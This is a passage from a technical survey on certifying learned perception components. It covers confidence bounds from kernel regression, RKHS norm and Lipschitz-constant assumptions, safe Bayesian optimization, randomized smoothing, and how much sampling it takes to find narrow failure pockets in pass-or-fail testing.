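The proof also requires engineers to fix the kernel in advance, so it does not cover a lengthscale that they refit as results arrive. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) relaxes one of these conditions by letting engineers tune λ on the data.

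### What β is for pass-or-fail trials

Since each outcome is 0 or 1, the noise lies in a range of length 1, and Hoeffding's lemma shows that it is sub-Gaussian with R = 1/2. With a norm limit of 2, an information gain of 10 and δ = 0.05,

β = 2 + 0.5 · √(2 × (10 + 1 + 3.0)) ≈ 4.6.

Users often take β = 2 instead, and some take 3 or 4. At first they had a reason to ignore the theory, because the bound that Chowdhury and Gopalan later improved set β to √(2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ)) after t trials. With the same inputs and 300 trials, that is about 1,400.

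Comparing the multipliers 4.6 and 2 understates the difference in band width, because σ(x) also depends on λ. When λ is close to 1, five unrelated conditions with 59 trials each have an information gain of about 10, σ is 0.129 at each condition, and the half-width of the band is 0.60. A user who enters a noise variance of 0.25 and takes two standard deviations reports a half-width of 0.13. The determinant form with λ = 0.1 gives a half-width of 0.48, which is still too wide to separate 0.97 from 0.95.

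Part of this width comes from treating pass-or-fail noise as sub-Gaussian. For a single condition, the exact binomial calculation needed 59 passes in 59 trials. The sub-Gaussian calculation needs 600 in 600 because it ignores that outcomes vary less when p is close to 1. *Open Problem* (2024) describes this problem for kernel methods and asks for a bound that avoids it.

*Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) proves an inequality that uses the noise variance. At p = 0.95 that variance is 0.0475, compared with R² = 0.25, so the noise term could shrink by a factor of up to about 2.3, but the norm term would remain.

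In several dimensions, the band may hardly narrow. Whitehouse and colleagues use a result that, for a Matérn kernel of smoothness ν in d dimensions, the information gain γ grows roughly like n^(d/(2ν + d)), where n is the number of trials. If engineers always test the condition with the largest σ, the guaranteed half-width is of order γ/√n everywhere, which shrinks only if d is less than 2ν. For a Matérn-5/2 kernel and six operating variables, the guaranteed half-width grows slowly with n.

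Whitehouse and colleagues fix this by making λ larger for longer test campaigns, but with six conditions, halving the guaranteed width would still take about 110 times as many trials. They also cite Tor Lattimore's proof that no general inequality of this type can depend less strongly on γ.

### Experiments with β = 2

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues tested the usual shortcut of setting β = 2 on 100 random functions of norm 10, generated with a Gaussian kernel. For each function, they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy observations. With the correct kernel, the band failed to contain the whole function in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

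The standard deviation across functions was 3,882. It would have been 4,453 if the band had always failed for some functions and never for the others, so most of the failures come from a minority of functions. An engineer with a single component cannot know whether its function is in that minority.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem. According to the paper, the observations lay between 0 and 1, but the check ran from −2 to 2. If this is not a misprint, many failures probably occurred far from any data, where the band extends only 2 above and below zero but a function of norm 10 can reach 10.

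In a second experiment, the band controlled which conditions the SafeOpt algorithm was allowed to test. SafeOpt searches for the maximum of a function and should only test conditions where the function is above a safety threshold. It judges this from the lower edge of the band and a limit on the function's slope. SafeOpt ran 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. A run "never started" if the band was too wide for SafeOpt to find any condition to test.

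| Setting | Runs that never started | Runs with an unsafe test, average | Runs with an unsafe test, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% |
| Valid formula, norm understated as 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% |
| Valid formula, true norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Valid formula, norm overstated as 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 |

On the worst function, β = 2 led to an unsafe test in 2,862 of 10,000 runs, and the valid formula with an understated norm led to an unsafe test in 1,338. The formula allowed a failure rate of 1%, so even a valid formula does not protect against failures when the norm is too small. With the true norm, there were no unsafe tests, but nearly a third of the runs could not begin. The lack of failures suggests that the bound is wider than these functions required.

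The experiments by Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe are closer to pass-or-fail testing, with functions of norm 2, noise of standard deviation 0.5 and 50 observations per data set. Their β ranged from 4.2 for δ = 0.1 to 4.9 for δ = 0.0001. For each of 50 functions, the bands contained the whole function in all 10,000 data sets. The factor missing from their theorem would widen the bands further at the λ = 0.5 they used, so the bound was very loose for these functions.

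### Can engineers know the norm?

Using these bounds requires a number for B. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues argue that nobody can currently derive one from realistic knowledge of a component, except in trivial cases. They find that each known formula for the norm requires information engineers don't have. Some formulas require the function's exact values, and give only a lower limit on the norm when applied to finitely many of them. The Fourier formula shows which functions have large norms, but engineers do not know the Fourier transform of p(x).

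Choosing a very large B doesn't solve the problem. In the experiment above, setting B to twice the true norm stopped more than two thirds of the runs before they began. Engineers also have no scale for judging whether a B of 20 is cautious or reckless.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe were more hopeful in their 2021 paper. They argued that the norm, unlike a constant such as β = 2, at least has a clear meaning as a measure of complexity, and that engineers could use domain knowledge to bound it. In one example they used a bound of 3 for a function whose true norm was 2, but they knew the norm because they had generated the function. They left a general method for finding such a bound to future work.

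The dip gives some support to both positions. For the Matérn-1/2 kernel, engineers can use the formula h√(ℓ/w) to turn a statement about dips into a value of B. If they are willing to say that the component has at most one deep dip, at least 0.02 wide, they get B = 3. As with self-similarity, though, this requires an assumption, in this case about the width of the narrowest dip. Smoother kernels have no comparably simple formula, and slightly rounding the dip's corners can change the norm enormously.

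Fiedler, Menn and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on the norm and propose using a limit on the function's slope instead.

### Estimating the norm from data

The simplest estimate is the norm of the surrogate's own curve. Among all functions in the RKHS that pass through a given set of exact values, the GP's posterior mean with λ = 0 has the smallest norm. The estimate therefore never exceeds the true norm, and it rises towards the true norm as engineers add conditions. If every tested condition has p = 0.97 because the trials missed the dip, the estimate is zero, while the true norm is 3. Any upper limit on the norm therefore requires an assumption about the function between the tested conditions.

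*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) uses a neural network to propose a limit B on the unknown function's norm. It then generates random functions that fit the data and whose norms it can compute. The algorithm accepts B if B exceeds the average of these norms by a safety margin. Otherwise, it generates more functions or multiplies B by a chosen factor. In an example with a true norm of 1, the accepted B was 5.71 after 5 observations, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

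The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ if the true norm is no larger than the random functions' long-run average norm. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, especially when the true norm is very large and there are few data. The probability 1 − δ covers only the error from averaging a finite number of random functions, which a computer can reduce by generating more. It does not measure the chance that the component is rougher than the random functions. How rough those functions are between observations depends on the limit the user sets on the bumps' weights.

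In one test that Tokmak and colleagues report, the true norm was 2 and the settings were deliberately too optimistic. SafeOpt with an assumed norm of 0.4 chose unsafe conditions, while the new algorithm raised its estimate of the norm and avoided them. The new algorithm also tuned the controller of a real pendulum without a failure, though over only 15 trials.

Tokmak and other colleagues published a successor in 2025. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) groups both methods with those that assume the unknown function is random. These methods bring back a version of the assumption that the fixed-function bounds had removed.

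Wenzel and colleagues instead estimate the function's norm from how the norm of the GP's curve grows on finer and finer grids. When the values at a set of conditions are exact, the function's squared norm equals the squared norm of the GP's curve plus that of the remaining error. If the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the error's squared norm shrinks as a power of the grid spacing. They fit that power law to the curve's computed norms and extrapolate to zero spacing. A variant adds up the expected future increases to get an upper limit on the norm.

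For the function sin(2πx) and one Matérn kernel, the true norm and its estimate were both 21.19, and the upper limit was 21.29. In every other case with a known norm, the upper limit was also at or above the true norm, except one where it was less than 0.01% too low.

Wenzel and colleagues describe the use of a finite number of grids as partly heuristic. The method also needs exact function values on dense grids, up to 513 points for one input and 6,561 for two, and pass-or-fail trials cannot supply exact values. Running 291 trials at each of 513 conditions, about 149,000 in all, would largely remove the need for a surrogate, but would still leave an error of about 0.01 in each pass rate when p = 0.97. With the Matérn-1/2 kernel and ℓ = 0.2, these random errors alone would give a flat component an apparent norm of about 2.3.

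### When the kernel is wrong

The function must have a limited norm under the kernel that the engineers use. With a Gaussian kernel, every function that has a finite norm under a long lengthscale also has one under a shorter lengthscale. But the norm can grow, because building a broad bump out of narrow ones takes more of them. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe are therefore only partly right to conclude that the error bound holds without change if the lengthscale is too short.

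The Fourier formula shows that the function's norm can grow by a factor of up to (true lengthscale / used lengthscale)^(d/2). With a true lengthscale of 0.5 and a used one of 0.2, the factor is at most 1.6 in one dimension but 15.6 in six. Engineers who shorten the lengthscale as a precaution should also increase B, and both changes widen the band.

The 2021 experiments with these two lengthscales had one input and found no failures when the lengthscale used was too short, presumably because of the slack in the bound. When the true lengthscale was 0.2 and the one used was 0.5, the bands failed more often than the bound allows for 2 of 50 functions at δ = 0.1 and for 13 of 50 at δ = 0.0001. These failures appeared with one method of generating random functions but not with the other, which sums randomly placed kernel functions, so a simulation study can easily miss the problem.

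Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe also proved a bound that allows for a wrong kernel. It assumes that the kernel used never differs from the true kernel by more than a known amount, and that the norm limit holds under the true kernel. In the experiment where the lengthscale was too long, the resulting bands always contained the function, but their average width was about 95. A function with norm 2 can only take values between −2 and 2, so a band of width 4 would have contained it without any data.

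Bogunovic and Krause (2021) instead assume that the true function stays within a distance η of some function with norm at most B. The weights wᵢ from the earlier derivation show what this adds. The departures change μ(x) by at most η Σ|wᵢ|, which is no more than η√(n/λ)·σ(x). The bound becomes

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ (β + η√(n/λ)) σ(x) + η.

With 500 trials, λ = 1 and η = 0.01, allowing for a kernel that is slightly wrong everywhere adds only 0.22 to β and 0.01 to the half-width. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues warn, however, that search methods designed for misspecified kernels may still test unsafe conditions. The allowance also helps little with a dip. Treating the dip at x = 0.62 as a departure from a flat line at 0.97 requires η = 0.67, which adds 15 to β and makes the half-width at least 0.67 at every condition, including those where the component works well.

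## Lipschitz and smoothness assumptions about the success probability

A limit on how steeply p(x) can change is easier to interpret than a limit on its norm. Suppose engineers know a number L such that, for any two conditions,

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|.

If the success probability p is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, it changes at a rate of at most L as the operating condition changes. On a fog density scale from 0 to 1, L = 2 means changing the density by 0.01 changes p by at most 0.02. For the detector with the dip at x = 0.62, the smallest valid L is 67, the slope of the dip's sides. With several operating conditions, L also depends on how engineers scale each one.

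Hölder continuity is weaker than Lipschitz continuity because it replaces |x − x′| in the bound with |x − x′|^α for some α between 0 and 1. With α = 1/2, it allows functions such as √x, whose slope is infinite at zero.

Neither Lipschitz continuity nor smoothness is the same as having a finite RKHS norm. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, points out that a Lipschitz kernel guarantees only that the functions in its RKHS are Hölder continuous with α = 1/2. For example, the RKHS of the Matérn-1/2 kernel contains |x − 0.5|^0.75, which is infinitely steep at 0.5 and so not Lipschitz. Under the Gaussian kernel with lengthscale ℓ, a function of norm B does have a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ. But a Lipschitz function need not have a finite norm under that kernel. The function with the dip has L = 67 and an infinite norm.

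### How far one tested condition reaches

If the success probability p has Lipschitz constant L and exceeds the requirement τ by a margin m at a tested condition x₀, then p(x) is at least τ + m − L|x − x₀| at any other condition x. Every condition within m/L of x₀ therefore meets the requirement. With τ = 0.95 and p(x₀) = 0.97, this radius is 0.02 if L = 1 and 0.0003 if L = 67. A norm limit of 3 under the Matérn-1/2 kernel with ℓ = 0.2 guarantees only Hölder continuity, which reduces the radius to 0.000004.

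Engineers do not know p(x₀), so they have to measure the margin from a lower confidence bound. After 59 passes in 59 trials, the bound is 0.9505 and the margin is 0.0005, which certifies almost nothing beyond x₀. To cover the whole range with L = 1, they could test 20 evenly spaced points and require a lower bound of 0.975 at each. For all 20 bounds to hold with 95% confidence, each can have at most a 0.0025 probability of being wrong. That takes 237 trials per point without a failure, or 4,740 in all. With L = 67, the same plan takes about 540,000 trials. If six operating conditions vary and L = 1, a regular grid needs about 14 billion points.

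A component needs a success probability of about 0.99995 to have an 80% chance of passing all 4,740 of those trials. Engineers can allow some failures if they run more trials. But if p is 0.97, no number of trials can extend the radius beyond 0.02/L.

Conditions near the edge of the acceptable region need the most evaluations, because the radius shrinks with the margin. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz found a similar pattern in certifying the approximate maximum of a Lipschitz function. The number of evaluations needed for accuracy ε is nearly proportional to the integral of 1/(max f − f(x) + ε)^d, so most evaluations are needed where the function is close to its maximum.

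Bounding each condition separately wastes some information. In *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, Keslin (2026) instead considers every function with Lipschitz constant L and discards those that fit the results as a whole too poorly. Keslin rejects a condition if no remaining function reaches the threshold τ there. The true function remains with probability 1 − α, so the chance of wrongly rejecting a good condition is at most α. Engineers could reverse the rule and accept a condition only if every remaining function reaches τ there. However, Keslin assumes normal noise and divides each misfit by the standard deviation of the results at that condition, so the misfit is undefined when every trial there passes and the standard deviation is zero.

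### A safe set that does not depend on the surrogate

The search algorithm SafeOpt can test unsafe conditions if its GP band is too narrow, so Fiedler and colleagues removed the band from the safety calculation and kept only the slope limit. They assume that the noise ε in each result never exceeds a known limit E in size. After a test at xₜ with result yₜ, the algorithm adds to its safe set every condition x for which

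yₜ − E − L|x − xₜ| ≥ τ.

The proof takes one line. Since yₜ = f(xₜ) + εₜ,

f(x) ≥ f(xₜ) − L|x − xₜ| = yₜ − εₜ − L|x − xₜ| ≥ yₜ − E − L|x − xₜ| ≥ τ.

If the starting set is safe, every later test is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. The GP only affects which safe condition is tested next, so a poor lengthscale can waste tests but cannot make the safe set wrong.

In the earlier experiment on 100 random functions, this algorithm made no unsafe tests. It failed to start in 0.018% of runs, compared with 30.4% for SafeOpt with the valid norm-based formula. It achieved 91% of the possible improvement over the threshold, compared with 82% for SafeOpt. These results show that knowing L is valuable, but not that engineers can obtain it. Fiedler and colleagues had generated the functions themselves, so they could set L by computing the steepest slope and adding 10%.

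Pass-or-fail trials satisfy the noise condition only with a bound E that is too large to be useful. The noise in a pass is 1 − p(xₜ), which could be anything up to 1, so E has to be 1. A pass then gives yₜ − E = 0, which certifies only that p is at least zero. The proof also works with an upper limit on the upward noise alone, but that limit has to be at most 0.05 to certify anything. To set it that low, the engineers would already have to know that p(xₜ) is at least 0.95.

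Averaging many trials does not provide certainty, because a component with p = 0.5 can pass a thousand times in a row, though this is unlikely. Engineers have to replace yₜ − E with a lower confidence bound, as in the 20-condition plan, and accept some chance that the bound is wrong.

### A theorem about random models

All of this requires a value for L. One possible source is the theorem by Bortolussi and colleagues that satisfaction functions are infinitely differentiable for certain random population models. A run of such a model is a sequence of jumps, such as infections and recoveries, together with their times. The parameters affect how probable each run is, but not whether it satisfies the formula, and the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters.

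The remaining difficulty is that a run can have any number of jumps, k. The derivative terms grow no faster than a power of k, while the probability of k jumps eventually falls faster than any power of k grows, so their sum over all k stays finite. The same argument applies to every higher derivative. Besides the earlier conditions on the model's transition rates, the proof requires that the formula cover a limited period of time and that the parameters lie in a closed, bounded region.

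A continuous derivative on a closed, bounded range has a maximum, so a finite L exists, but this does not determine its value. In the earlier example, which required fewer than four arrivals in one unit of time, the steepest slope of the success probability is 0.22 per unit of arrival rate. If the formula instead required fewer than 300 arrivals in 100 units of time, the steepest slope would be 2.3, about ten times as large, although both success probabilities are infinitely differentiable.

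### Smoothness from variation in the conditions

The main idea of that proof carries over to a learned component. Let Pₓ be the distribution of complete scenes under condition x, including every detail that affects the outcome. Let A be the set of scenes in which the component passes. Then p(x) = Pₓ(A), and

|p(x) − p(x′)| = |Pₓ(A) − Pₓ′(A)| ≤ TV(Pₓ, Pₓ′).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The bound holds for any component, however erratic its network is.

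Suppose x is a nominal fog density, and the actual density in each trial varies normally around x with standard deviation s. Suppose also that the rest of the scene depends on x only through the actual density. The two normal curves cross halfway between x and x′, so

TV(Pₓ, Pₓ′) = 2Φ(|x − x′| / 2s) − 1 ≤ 0.4 |x − x′| / s.

L is therefore at most 0.4/s. The same limit holds with several operating conditions if each has independent jitter of size s.

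Research on adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to fool a classifier, uses the same effect. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to the input many times and return the classifier's most common answer. Their theorem assumes nothing about the classifier. If the classifier is right with probability p under noise with standard deviation s, then after the input moves by a distance r it is still right with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s). The worst case is a classifier that is right on one side of a straight boundary and wrong on the other.

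*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman et al., 2019) gives a more general version. Averaging any function with values between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise with standard deviation s gives a function whose Φ⁻¹ transform has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s. In a surrogate with a probit link, that transform is the latent function.

For high success probabilities, the limit on the probit scale is much more useful than 0.4/s. With s = 0.05, L is at most 8, and a condition with p = 0.97 certifies a radius of 0.0025. The probit limit certifies 0.012 from the same evidence. Covering the whole range takes about 51,000 trials without a failure using L = 8, but only 7,700 (308 at each of 25 conditions) using the probit limit, and neither calculation uses a kernel.

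However, the variation has to be in the operating condition itself. Varying the clouds or the airport does not help if the exact fog density can still be determined from each image, because two densities then never produce the same image and the total variation distance is 1. Sensor noise makes images at neighbouring densities overlap, but usually far too little to help. Suppose an image has a million pixels, each with noise of 1% of the brightness range, and a fog change of 0.01 shifts every pixel by 0.1%. Across the whole image, the shift is then 100 noise standard deviations, and the resulting limit on L is 4,000.

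### What jitter does to the dip

With jitter of 0.05, the detector's success probability at a nominal density of 0.62 is 0.917. The jitter shrinks the dip from 0.67 to about 0.05, and the steepest slope is 0.65, well below the guaranteed limit of 8. The curve is smooth because jitter averages the dip with its surroundings, but the detector still fails 70% of the time when the actual density is 0.62.

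At this level of jitter, averaging makes the problem easier to find, because the averaged probability is below 0.95 over 14% of the range, while the original dip covers 2%. With jitter of 0.15, though, the lowest averaged probability is 0.952, so the detector meets the requirement at every nominal density.

The average is the right quantity if the fog density changes from one image to the next, because it then describes the long-run success rate. But if the density stays at 0.62 for a whole approach, every image in that approach has a 70% chance of failure. The jitter in testing also has to match the variation in service. If the actual density varies by only 0.01, the success probability at a nominal 0.62 is 0.72, not 0.92.

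Engineers who add jitter only to make p(x) smoother are certifying a different quantity. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem because their classifier adds the same noise whenever it runs.

### Estimating L

Where natural variation is too small to help, engineers need to get the Lipschitz constant L from another source. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulations, and say that practitioners must judge the assumption case by case. This seems reasonable for a controller. For a detector, engineers can use physics to predict how quickly fog reduces contrast, but not how the network responds to lower contrast. They can test more conditions in simulation, but still only finitely many.

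Samples alone cannot validate L. Even if engineers knew p exactly at some conditions, the largest slope between any two of them would only be a lower bound on L. If all those conditions miss the dip, that slope is zero, although L is 67.

With noisy results, the largest observed slope can exceed the Lipschitz constant, so it is not a guaranteed lower bound. If the success probability p is 0.97 everywhere and engineers run 100 trials at each of two conditions 0.01 apart, the pass rates typically differ by about 0.024. This gives an apparent slope of 2.4, although the true slope is zero.

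Keslin states that nobody can estimate an upper bound on L without sampling every condition, and instead constructs a lower confidence bound, the smallest L for which some function fits the results acceptably. Keslin proves that this bound converges to the true value as the number of randomly chosen conditions grows, assuming normal noise with bounded variance and more than three trials per condition. Keslin also suggests lowering the confidence level so that the bound exceeds L more often. This compensates for noise, but not for a dip in the success probability at conditions where no trial was run.

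*On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* (Huang, 2023) describes several methods that instead try to estimate L itself. Strongin's method (1973) multiplies the largest observed slope by a chosen factor. For functions of one variable, Wood and Zhang (1996) fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest observed slopes and use its finite upper end as the estimate of L. Both methods extrapolate from observed slopes, so neither can predict a dip when all the observed values are identical.

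*Batch Bayesian Optimization via Local Penalization* (2015) estimates the Lipschitz constant L as the steepest slope of a fitted Gaussian process. In the paper's test, the estimate approached the true value as data accumulated, though more slowly with more noise. Using such an estimate to check the surrogate would be circular, because a surrogate that has smoothed over a dip in the success probability also gives an L that is too small.

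*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) proves that, for noise-free data, its running estimate of the Lipschitz constant becomes valid after finitely many evaluations. But the number of evaluations depends on the unknown function, so users cannot tell when they have reached it.

Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, worked out how much data is needed to estimate a Lipschitz constant L. They assume a known limit K on the second derivatives, which bounds how quickly the slope can change. For exact values on a d-dimensional unit cube, Huang's thesis shows that guaranteeing an error below ε takes at least (K/20ε)^d evaluations. Suppose the bottom of the dip is rounded over a distance of 0.001, so that K is about 134,000. Estimating L to within 10 then takes at least 670 evaluations with one operating condition and about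 10¹⁷ with six. These figures are for general functions, and a function that stays between 0 and 1 may need fewer evaluations.

Noise makes the problem much harder. With Gaussian noise and randomly placed trials, the number of trials needed to reach an error of ε with d operating conditions grows like ε^(−(d + 4)), apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the error takes 32 times as many trials with one operating condition and about 1,000 times as many with six. Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves the best possible rates. It divides the space into cells, fits a plane to the results in each cell and returns the steepest slope.

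*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) helps explain why extra dimensions require so many more samples. Measuring the steepest slope requires two samples close to the steepest point, on opposite sides of it and roughly in line with the steepest direction. Random samples rarely meet these conditions in six dimensions.

The assumption about K is also strong, because for a success probability with one operating condition it limits L without any trials. A slope of g cannot level off in less than a distance of g/K, and p changes by at least g²/(2K) over that distance. Since p stays between 0 and 1, L is at most √(2K) whenever K is 8 or more. With K = 134,000, this bound is 518, which is valid but too large to be useful here. Engineers who cannot justify a value for L are unlikely to find K easier to justify.

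Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L for another reason, which is that collecting the data could require testing unsafe conditions, and their algorithm must never do that. This objection matters less in a simulator, where a failure does no harm.

### The slope of the network and the slope of p(x)

A neural network has a Lipschitz constant of its own, which limits how much its output changes when the input image changes. Engineers can compute an upper bound on this constant from the weights, without running any trials. The simplest bound is the product of each layer's maximum amplification of a change. For 20 layers that can each double a change, this bound is about a million. Cohen and colleagues describe bounds of this type as very loose for networks capable of difficult tasks, and Huang notes that finding a tight bound is NP-hard even for simple networks.

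Even the network's exact Lipschitz constant would not give a Lipschitz constant for the success probability p(x). The image may change abruptly with x, for example when a building starts to hide the runway. Each trial also turns the network's continuous score into a pass or a failure, so in a single fixed scene the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 when the score crosses the cutoff, even if the score changes gradually.

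Engineers can relate the two constants if they also know how scores vary between scenes. Suppose the mix of scenes is the same at every x and the score in each scene changes by at most Λ per unit of x. Between x and x′, a scene can switch from pass to fail only if its score at x is within Λ|x − x′| of the cutoff. If the probability density of scores near the cutoff is at most c, then L ≤ cΛ. With Λ in the millions, the bound is useless. Estimating c also takes trials at every condition.

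The true L can be small even when the network's Lipschitz constant is enormous. Suppose the detector works up to some fog density in each scene and fails beyond it. If those densities are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9, p(x) falls with a slope of only 2 over that range, although the outcome in each scene is a step. Variation in clouds and airports makes p(x) smoother here only because the detector fails at different densities in different scenes. If it fails at the same density in every scene, p(x) drops as abruptly as the outcome in a single scene.

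## Narrow failure regions that sampling misses

If a detector fails at the same few conditions in scene after scene, its success probability p(x) has a failure pocket, a small region where p(x) falls sharply below its surroundings. A pocket's width is the distance across the region where p(x) is below τ, measured in the narrowest direction. Its depth is how far p(x) falls, and its volume is the share of all conditions that lie inside it. The dip at x = 0.62 is just under 0.02 wide and 0.67 deep. With one operating condition, volume equals width, so the dip contains just under 2% of the conditions. With six operating conditions, a cube spanning a fifth of each condition's range has a volume of only 0.2⁶ = 0.000064.

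A pocket must be narrow as well as sharply bounded. If a detector fails at every fog density above 0.9, p(x) may fall as steeply there as it does at the dip, but the failures cover a tenth of the range, so even a short test campaign would reveal them. The engineers would only be unsure where the boundary lies.

A detector with p = 0.97 fails 3% of the time even at ordinary conditions, so a single failed trial is not enough to identify a pocket. Repeating the trial at the same condition with new scenes helps distinguish a chance failure from a pocket. Ten independent trials produce three or more failures only 0.3% of the time at an ordinary condition, but 99.8% of the time at the bottom of the dip.

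### Evidence from perception systems

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 three-dimensional models of vehicles and street objects and showed the images to the classifier Inception-v3. The classifier was right 83% of the time on 36 ordinary views of each object. In random positions and rotations, it was right for only 3.09% of images of the median object, so the narrow regions here are those where it succeeds. When they started from a pose the classifier got right and changed one rotation angle, the smallest change that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees. Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, 75.5% also fooled the object detector YOLOv3. Random testing would expose failures this common almost immediately, but testing only the ordinary views would miss them.

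*Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) reports a search for errors inside the range of the training conditions. The networks were trained on half a million rendered images with random camera and light settings. Starting from an image that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, the search algorithm moved the camera and found a misclassified image nearby in 71% of cases, with an average change of 1.83% of the range. Changing the lights worked in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%. Three vision transformers were more fragile, with errors in about 85% of cases after camera changes of about 1.3%.

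These results are weaker evidence of pockets than they may seem. The network was wrong on a quarter of random test images, so errors near a correct image are not surprising. Each search also used one fixed object, so the network was either right or wrong at each camera setting, and the distance to the nearest error does not give the size of the failing region. Madan and colleagues found no clear pattern when they plotted the errors against the camera settings. This suggests that p(x), which averages over objects, is fairly even, although a small pocket in ten dimensions might not show up in plots of two or three settings at a time.

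Other errors depend on the exact pixels. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that a fixed one-pixel change caused errors in the networks of the time in 30% of cases. *Lost in Translation* (2024) shows that tiny shifts also change the outputs of the newer models DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. If these errors happen at different places in different images, they lower p(x) a little everywhere instead of creating a narrow failure region.

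Recent tests of perception systems mostly show broad declines in performance. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) mapped how well the detector YOLOv8 performed across fog densities and sun altitudes in the driving simulator CARLA. Detection was significantly worse in dense fog and low light, particularly when other objects blocked the view. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared clear weather, fog, rain and night, and found detection least stable at night.

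*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) tested a network that estimates a spacecraft's orientation. On real images with harsh, sun-like lighting, the median error was between 64 and 88 degrees, depending on the training run, and the network's stated confidence did not indicate that its estimates were this far off. The errors were spread widely. If the network had been confusing the spacecraft with a flipped copy, they would have clustered near 180 degrees.

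Even a broad failure can start abruptly between two tested conditions. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) tested an ordinary camera detector on simulated construction sites, using average precision, a score from 0 to 100. In a sandy yard, the detector scored 10.4 by day and 11.1 under floodlights at night, but only 0.3 when the floodlights were a tenth as bright. Engineers who tested only the first two conditions would have concluded that lighting hardly mattered. In a yard full of steel reinforcement cages, the same detector scored 0.0 both by day and at night, because the cages caused it to draw one false box over most of the image. A surrogate fitted to lighting levels at other sites could not have predicted this failure.

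*RoboLab* (2026) also found steady performance in simulated tests of robot control policies, which succeeded 90% to 100% of the time across different shadows, colour temperatures and a 500-fold range of light intensity. However, success often required the wrist camera to stay close to its normal position, so a policy that is robust to one condition can still be sensitive to another.

The recent evidence points to large failing regions that a modest test plan would find. It doesn't show how common narrow ones are, because testing at a few lighting levels, or averaging results over "night", would rarely reveal one.

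### How many conditions it takes to hit a pocket

If engineers pick n conditions uniformly at random, they miss a failure region that fills a fraction v of the space with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. The dip fills 2% of the space, so 60 conditions would all miss it with probability 0.98⁶⁰, or about 0.30. The engineers would need 149 conditions to bring that probability below 5%.

Spreading the conditions out helps. With one random condition in each of 60 equal slices of the range, the chance of missing the dip is 0.12. With 50 evenly spaced conditions, any interval 0.02 wide has at least one inside it or on its edge. But the grid 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99 misses the dip, because it includes only the dip's endpoints, 0.61 and 0.63, where p(x) is still 0.97.

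Adding operating conditions makes a failure region of the same width much harder to find by sampling. The table gives the numbers for a cube of side 0.2.

| Operating conditions | Volume of the cube | Random trials for a 95% chance of a hit | Regular grid that always hits the cube or its edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 14 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 74 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 1,871 | 625 |
| 6 | 0.000064 | about 47,000 | 15,625 |

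A single trial inside the dip may not reveal it, because the average success probability there is 0.635 and the trial is more likely to pass than fail. Engineers who run one trial at each random condition need 409 trials for a 95% chance of at least one failure inside the dip. By then they should also expect about 12 failures elsewhere from the ordinary 3% failure rate. They would need repeated trials near each failure to tell which ones came from the dip.

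Ruling out a pocket takes even more conditions. With the dip's Lipschitz constant of 67 and a margin of 0.02, testing one condition rules out failure only within 0.02/67 = 0.0003 on either side. Covering the range therefore takes roughly 1,700 evenly spaced conditions, even if engineers could measure p(x) without noise. This is far more than 50 because a Lipschitz constant of 67 also allows dips about 0.02 deep and 0.0006 wide, which the tests must rule out too.

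### How a wrong surrogate misdirects active sampling

Active sampling can make a missed pocket even less likely to come to light. A common rule for locating the edge of the acceptable region, called Straddle, chooses the condition with the highest value of

1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − t|,

where μ and σ are the surrogate's latent mean and standard deviation, and t is the latent value at the requirement, 2.94 for τ = 0.95. The first term favours uncertain conditions and the second favours conditions near the predicted boundary.

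Suppose again that the engineers know f exactly at 0.60 and 0.64 and use the Matérn-5/2 kernel with ℓ = 0.2 and s = 2. At x = 0.62, the surrogate's mean is 3.48 and its standard deviation is 0.041, so the score is 0.08 − 0.53 = −0.45. Suppose also that the detector fails in very dense fog, and the surrogate predicts a boundary near x = 0.9. The second term is zero at that boundary, so the score there cannot be negative, however many trials the engineers run. Straddle will therefore never choose x = 0.62 while the surrogate predicts a boundary elsewhere.

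Refitting the lengthscale to smooth new results can shrink the reported uncertainty at 0.62 even further.

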